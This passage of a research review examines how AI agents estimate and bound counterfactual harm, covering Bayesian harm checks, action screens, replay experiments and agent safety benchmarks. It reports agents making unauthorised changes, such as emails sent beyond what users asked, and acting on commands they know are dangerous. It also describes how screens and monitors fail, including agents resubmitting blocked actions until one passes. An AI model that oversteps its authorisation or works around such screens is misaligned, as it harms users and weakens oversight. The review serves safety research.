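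A cap on harm does not by itself give the harm–benefit guarantee, since a system could do 1% harm and no good. But the guarantee follows from the cap if the system raises accuracy enough. The gain in accuracy, which a trial can measure without counterfactuals, equals benefit minus harm. So if harm is at most $\alpha$ and the gain is at least $\lambda\alpha$, the benefit is at least $1+\lambda$ times the harm. With a cap of 1% and a gain of five percentage points, the guarantee holds for any $\lambda$ up to 5.

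Later work avoids the monotonicity assumptions by changing what counts as harm. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert proposes a set of possible answers, then the AI removes some and adds others. Harm means that the AI removed a correct answer the expert had proposed. Both the expert's set and the final set are recorded for each case, so no counterfactual inference is needed. The AI scores all answers the same way but uses separate cut-offs for those the expert proposed and those the expert left out. Calibration keeps the probability of losing a correct answer below a chosen limit, provided that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The guarantee doesn't cover what the expert then decides.

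*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conversations. The method adjusts its cut-offs after each problem to hold the long-run rate of violations near its target, with no assumptions about how people behave. It kept to its targets in simulated medical diagnosis and in a study in which people solved picture puzzles. Users define harm by a rule. If the rule protects only answers in the person's latest proposal, an AI that talks someone out of a correct answer in one round can drop that answer in the next without a violation. A rule that protects every answer the person has proposed would count this as a violation.

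### Planning for the worst plausible theory

All the bounds so far assume a fixed description of what could be true, such as a list of states or a set of labels. An agent in a less familiar setting may have many competing theories of how the world works. It can weight each theory by its posterior probability, which combines the theory's prior plausibility with how well it predicted the data.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, including "this person ends up worse off than under the default". Suppose four theories remain:

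| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average probability of harm is 0.062, so an agent with a limit of 0.1 would go ahead. If theory C is true, the real risk is 0.4. Bengio and colleagues' simplest rule picks the theory with the largest product, here C, and uses its harm estimate of 0.4. They prove that with enough independent data this estimate is at least the true probability of harm, because the true theory eventually outweighs all the others. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

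Another rule also works when the data aren't independent. The agent lists the theories from most to least probable, keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total up to and including it, and takes the highest probability of harm among those it keeps. With $\alpha=0.05$ it keeps A, B and C, and with $\alpha=0.01$ it keeps D as well. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$, so if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times that prior, the agent keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

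Meeting that condition can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that chose among 10 options for up to 25 steps, where any reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. With 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was large, the check usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the check performed about as well as the plain average, which has no such guarantee.

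Counterfactual harm adds a difficulty because theories that differ only in the coupling predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. Suppose the true theory puts the harm at 0.1 and has a probability of 0.01, while a theory with the same predictions puts the harm at 0.01 and has a probability of 0.99. The largest-product rule picks the harm estimate of 0.01 however much data arrives. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires every theory to predict different data. The running-total rule doesn't require this, but it protects the agent only if $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the improbable coupling. If the hospital includes every coupling and keeps them all, the worst case is again 0.2 for both drugs.

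To get the harm–benefit guarantee this way, the agent can accept an action only if the action's gain in expected utility is at least $\lambda$ times its harm under every theory the agent has kept. *CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar test to language-model agents that do jobs such as restarting a service or migrating a database. The agent acts only if a lower confidence limit on the action's effect is at least zero under every candidate causal graph. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) derives a comparable bound for agents that act only if every retained graph predicts a benefit. In both papers, "harm" means a bad average effect, so treatment 2 would pass their tests.

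Both papers also state that they bound the probability that the agent acts and causes harm, which differs from the probability of harm given that it acts. If that joint probability is at most 5% and the agent acts on only a tenth of proposals, up to half of its actions could be harmful. Both bounds also depend on the true graph being among the candidates.

### When the posterior is only an approximation

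Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, since no realistic agent can compute an exact posterior over all theories. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the kind of error. If the approximation never understates the true theory's probability by more than a factor of $c$, the agent can keep the same guarantee by dividing $\alpha$ by $c$, because the true theory still passes the lower threshold. However, the lower threshold also admits more theories and leads the agent to block more actions.

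An additive error is much more damaging. In the explosion experiment, the guarantee has to allow for the true theory's posterior falling to about 0.00005, so an error of 0.0001 could reduce that posterior to zero and remove the theory from the agent's list. Trained networks and samplers often make errors of this kind. An encoder that settles on one explanation, or a particle filter that has dropped the right history, gives the true theory no weight, and no choice of $\alpha$ can return it to the list. The agent also has to search its list for the most pessimistic theory, and an incomplete search makes the harm look smaller.

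*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, gives up the bound on the true risk. It describes a system called Scientist AI, in which a network approximates the posterior and a separate check withholds dangerous answers. The check uses the average over theories instead of the worst one, as did an earlier proposal for the system, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). If the network's error is at most $\eta$, the agent can keep the posterior probability of harm below a limit by adding $\eta$ to the network's estimate before comparing it with the limit. But the posterior itself may be wrong. In the table above, even a perfect approximation would give 0.062 when the true risk is 0.4.

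The check compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) This resembles a comparison with a default action, but it uses the event's overall probability in each case instead of the coupling. Both of the hospital's drugs lower the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.2, so both pass if the harmful event is "the patient dies". To catch treatment 2, the designer would have to define the event as a death that would not have happened without the drug.

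The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network that systematically underestimates harm. It groups possible networks by how well they fit the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous network is then at most $C\times R$. The proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that they should be, because a dangerous network would need many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward a network for the effects of its answers. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice.

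The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which matter most for an agent approximating counterfactual harm. It also needs a separate assumption that individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the system's answers over a limited period. This would require a proven relation between the risk of each answer and the risk of the whole sequence.

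## Do these errors matter for agents in use?

A simple experiment would show whether an agent underestimates harm in practice. Before each action, the agent records how much harm it expects. Afterward, a tester restores the starting situation, runs the default with the same noise, and measures how much worse off the action left people than the default did. If the agent's estimates are accurate on average, the average measured harm over many actions should match the average estimate. Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, though several studies contain parts of it.

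### Rerunning the same situation

Testers can measure harm in many software environments because they can save and restore the environment's state. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) studies recovery steps, which try to get a failing language-model agent back on track. It continues a run from the same state with and without the recovery step, and counts a rescue when the step turns a failure into a success and a harm when it does the reverse. A harm in this sense is counterfactual harm with "no recovery" as the default. The paired outcomes can also train a predictor of when recovery is likelier to rescue a run than to harm it, and this predictor comes close to the full experiment. *TwinCheck* (2026) also counts rescues and harms, using exact replay, for a check that can replace an agent's next tool call before the call runs.

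Other replay tools start from a failure and look for its cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that the best accuracy at identifying the responsible step on one benchmark was only about 14%, and argues that investigators should change a step and see whether the outcome changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before a suspect action, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo and compares the success rates.

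The continuations use fresh random samples, so this comparison gives an average effect but not the coupling needed to measure harm. Reruns also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs chose the same page element in only 28% of cases. Chance differences between such runs can hide the effect of a single action.

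### A planner tested against known consequences

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested a planner in seven simulated systems with known equations. Each system has 10 or 20 variables, and each variable's next value depends on some of the current values plus noise. An action sets one or two variables. The danger is that another variable, which many others influence, reaches a threshold within three steps.

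In each episode the planner receives six candidate actions. It simulates each one with a learned model, taking the action at the first step and doing nothing afterwards. It rejects any action whose predicted path reaches the threshold, then picks the remaining action with the best predicted value of a goal variable. If no action is left, it defers. Deferring is the right answer in a quarter of the episodes.

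The causal model has a small network for each variable and learns a sparse graph of which variables influence which. When an action sets a variable, it overrides that variable's network. The three models it was compared with lack this structure. One compresses the state and predicts the next one with a single network, one is a recurrent network, and one is a small transformer. All three receive the action as another input, so Madapathi also tested them with a wrapper that sets the chosen variables correctly.

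The table shows excess safety violations, scaled so that an oracle with the true equations scores 0 and a planner that assumes actions change nothing scores 1. Training included only actions that set one variable.

| System and actions | Causal model | Best rival, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
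| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The causal model also predicted the state three steps ahead more accurately than its rivals in all 396 paired comparisons. However, better predictions did not always make the planner safer. With 10 variables and one-variable actions, the causal model beat the best rival in only 8 of 15 paired runs. In that setting, 14.0% of episodes ended in a violation with the causal model, 15.1% with the best rival, 8.6% with the oracle and 33.5% with no model. False alarms were rare, since the planner with the causal model reached the goal in 73% of episodes, out of a possible 75%.

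Even the oracle missed some dangers because it started from a noisy reading of the state and left the random noise out of its simulation. The learned planners also predict a single path for each action, so they can miss a violation that happens only when the noise is unfavourable.

Causal structure helped only when Madapathi attached it to the observed variables. In another version, the model learned its own compressed description of the state and scored worse than every rival, at 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20 (lower is better). In that version, an action on the third variable changed the third number in the compressed description, which might represent something else. Training the original causal model on counterfactual pairs made no difference with 10 variables but improved its score from 0.41 to 0.33 with 20. Giving the model the true graph improved its score only to 0.24 with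 10 variables and 0.34 with 20, so most of the remaining error had other sources, such as imperfectly learned equations and noisy readings.

In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the causal model cut violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, but withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned an empty graph in every run. The original test could not detect this because every action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that a variable set to a value would take that value. The unsafe values also lay outside the training range, and when Madapathi moved them inside it, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. In that corrected test, the model with the empty graph had no violations, although it could not predict any indirect effect.

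The violations Madapathi counts are bad outcomes rather than counterfactual harm. An action counts as unsafe even if the variable would have reached the threshold without that action, and a small excess counts the same as a large one. The simulator already uses the same noise for every action in an episode, so a tester could measure harm by adding one run with no action.

### Do language-model agents foresee side effects?

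*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, all since superseded, on 201 office tasks with harmless instructions. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, including 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a typical case, an agent replies to a customer's email, as asked, but also comments on a linked internal ticket.

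Ambiguous requests caused many of these errors. For example, when two emails matched the user's description, agents often forwarded one without asking which the user meant, despite instructions to ask. On tasks with no ambiguity, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The test measures whether the user permitted a change, not whether it left anyone worse off.

In *SEAM* (2026), the hazard appears only on the agent's screen. General-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 71–92% of tasks without step-by-step thinking and in 18–52% with it. They completed 92–99.6% of matching harmless tasks, so false alarms were uncommon. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate of harmful actions fell to 1–22%. The agents evidently could identify the action as dangerous but often failed to infer the hazard from the screen. *SEAM* counts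 harmful actions without comparing them with a default.

Tang, Li and Li (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, similarly found that a model may call a command dangerous when asked but run it when acting as an agent. They added a separate verifier that reviews an abstract description of each proposed action, and the complete system reduced risky actions by 55.3%. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also found that agents in simple grid worlds often represent relevant information more reliably than they act on it. Knowing about a danger doesn't ensure that it affects an agent's choice, so a harm-averse agent may need to estimate harm as a separate step.

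### Screening actions with a predicted future

A world model can add that step by predicting what an action will lead to, so that a screen can block dangerous actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, agents that could request one, and agents whose actions had to pass a screen. When predictions were optional, agents requested one in 25–47% of office-type tasks and at most 16% of simulated household tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports similarly low use, which falls further as models become larger or more capable.

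The compulsory screen raised the safety score on office-type tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four models tested. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one model and fell for the other three. With the screen, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text on office-type tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues found that predictors with fairly high accuracy could still miss many risky actions. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, for example, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate. They also found that several models missed far more risky actions when predicting beyond the next action.

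Better predictions of the next action's results did not solve this. For one model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a copy of the environment. The safety score, which is based on rule violations rather than counterfactual harm, was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions and 76.8 with no screen. When they reversed the screen's verdicts, the score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The score probably rose because an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of false alarms.

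*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error. A model reads a web agent's proposed action and a security policy, predicts the outcome, and decides whether to execute the action, ask the user or block it. For example, the model may correctly predict that a software update will install but fail to mention that the source is unverified. The table covers 300 cases, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

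| Model | Disallowed actions approved, of 240 | Safe actions not approved, of 60 | Correct decisions to ask, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 36 |

Hu and colleagues warn against ranking the commercial models by these figures, since their settings differed. They also built a screen from two specially trained models, and it approved no disallowed actions in these cases. But on 30 sets of three closely matched cases (one to execute, one to ask about and one to block), it got all three right only 9% of the time. Despite its good overall result, it could not reliably detect small changes in what the user had authorised. The benchmark tests decisions about a policy and doesn't measure how much harm any action would have caused.

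### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

An outside observer may see an agent's decisions and their results but not its internal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives what such an observer can infer about the harm the agent expects to cause. It assumes that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, that utility is 0 or 1, and that the observer knows how often each decision succeeds. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about each decision's effects match the real effects in the environment the observer has seen.

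Let $p_0$ be the success rate of the default and $p_d$ that of the agent's decision. The theorem's proof defines harm as the probability that the default would succeed and the decision would fail. This probability lies between $\max\{0,p_0-p_d\}$ and $\min\{p_0,1-p_d\}$, the same bounds as for the hospital's survival rates. The formula printed in the theorem instead bounds the probability that both would succeed. For either of the hospital's drugs, it would put the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of treated patients die.

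The paper's example is a medical AI whose patients fall into five equally common types. The default treatment works for types 3 and 4, and the alternative works for types 1, 2 and 4. Given only the success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected harm from the alternative could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The true harm is 0.2, because only type 3 does worse with the alternative. If the observer also knows each patient's blood pressure, which is high in types 1 and 4, the upper limit falls to 0.2.

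The same data confine the true harm and the harm the agent expects to this interval, but the two can differ. A tester therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that maximises expected utility underestimates harm. They can learn more from the behaviour of an agent known to be harm-averse. If an agent with $\lambda=4$ chooses the alternative when the default is available, it must expect a harm of at most 0.05, because the gain in success is only 0.2. A tester who knew from a simulator that the true harm was 0.2 could conclude that the agent had underestimated it.

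Weaker assumptions widen the interval. If the agent's beliefs about each success rate could be wrong by 0.1, the upper limit without blood pressure data rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the recorded utility, the observer can't infer its preferences in a new setting. The paper also proves that if the environment changes in an unknown way, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

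### Do safeguards make up for the errors?

Some errors in estimating harm have little effect. In the aripiprazole study, the expected harm was so small compared with the benefit that even a tenfold error would matter little to an agent with moderate harm aversion. A safe default also helps, because an unsure agent can defer or ask. Someone can undo a reversible action after noticing a mistake, and a human reviewer can stop some mistakes beforehand.

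These safeguards have gaps. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace, for example through an email that the agent couldn't take back. An agent needs to know what its tools do to identify irreversible actions, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a census of 98,291 tools that found the tools' labels too coarse for this. Predictions that sound reasonable can also mislead human reviewers. In Hu and colleagues' study, people judged 86% of the predictions from ten open models to be plausible, and disallowed actions were about as common among the plausible predictions as in the whole test.

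Searching for the best action makes missed harms more likely because, as with simulation, the search favours plans whose harm the agent underestimates. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. An agent that revises blocked actions is also searching for one that passes. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 approved one disallowed action in nine as a screen. A screen with that error rate may let more through when the agent can keep trying.

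A wider search can also take an agent beyond its training data. Without the wrapper, two of Madapathi's three rival methods were less safe when actions set two variables at once instead of one, because their training had not included such actions. These tests used six candidates per episode, so they don't show what happens when an agent considers thousands. In Zhao and colleagues' office-style tasks, the compulsory screen improved safety even though agents could revise and resubmit blocked actions, so searching does not always defeat a screen.

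The argument that these errors are minor is therefore strongest for an agent that chooses among a few familiar, reversible actions and can safely defer. It is much weaker if the agent invents long plans and makes changes it can't undo, because a single missed harm may then be permanent.
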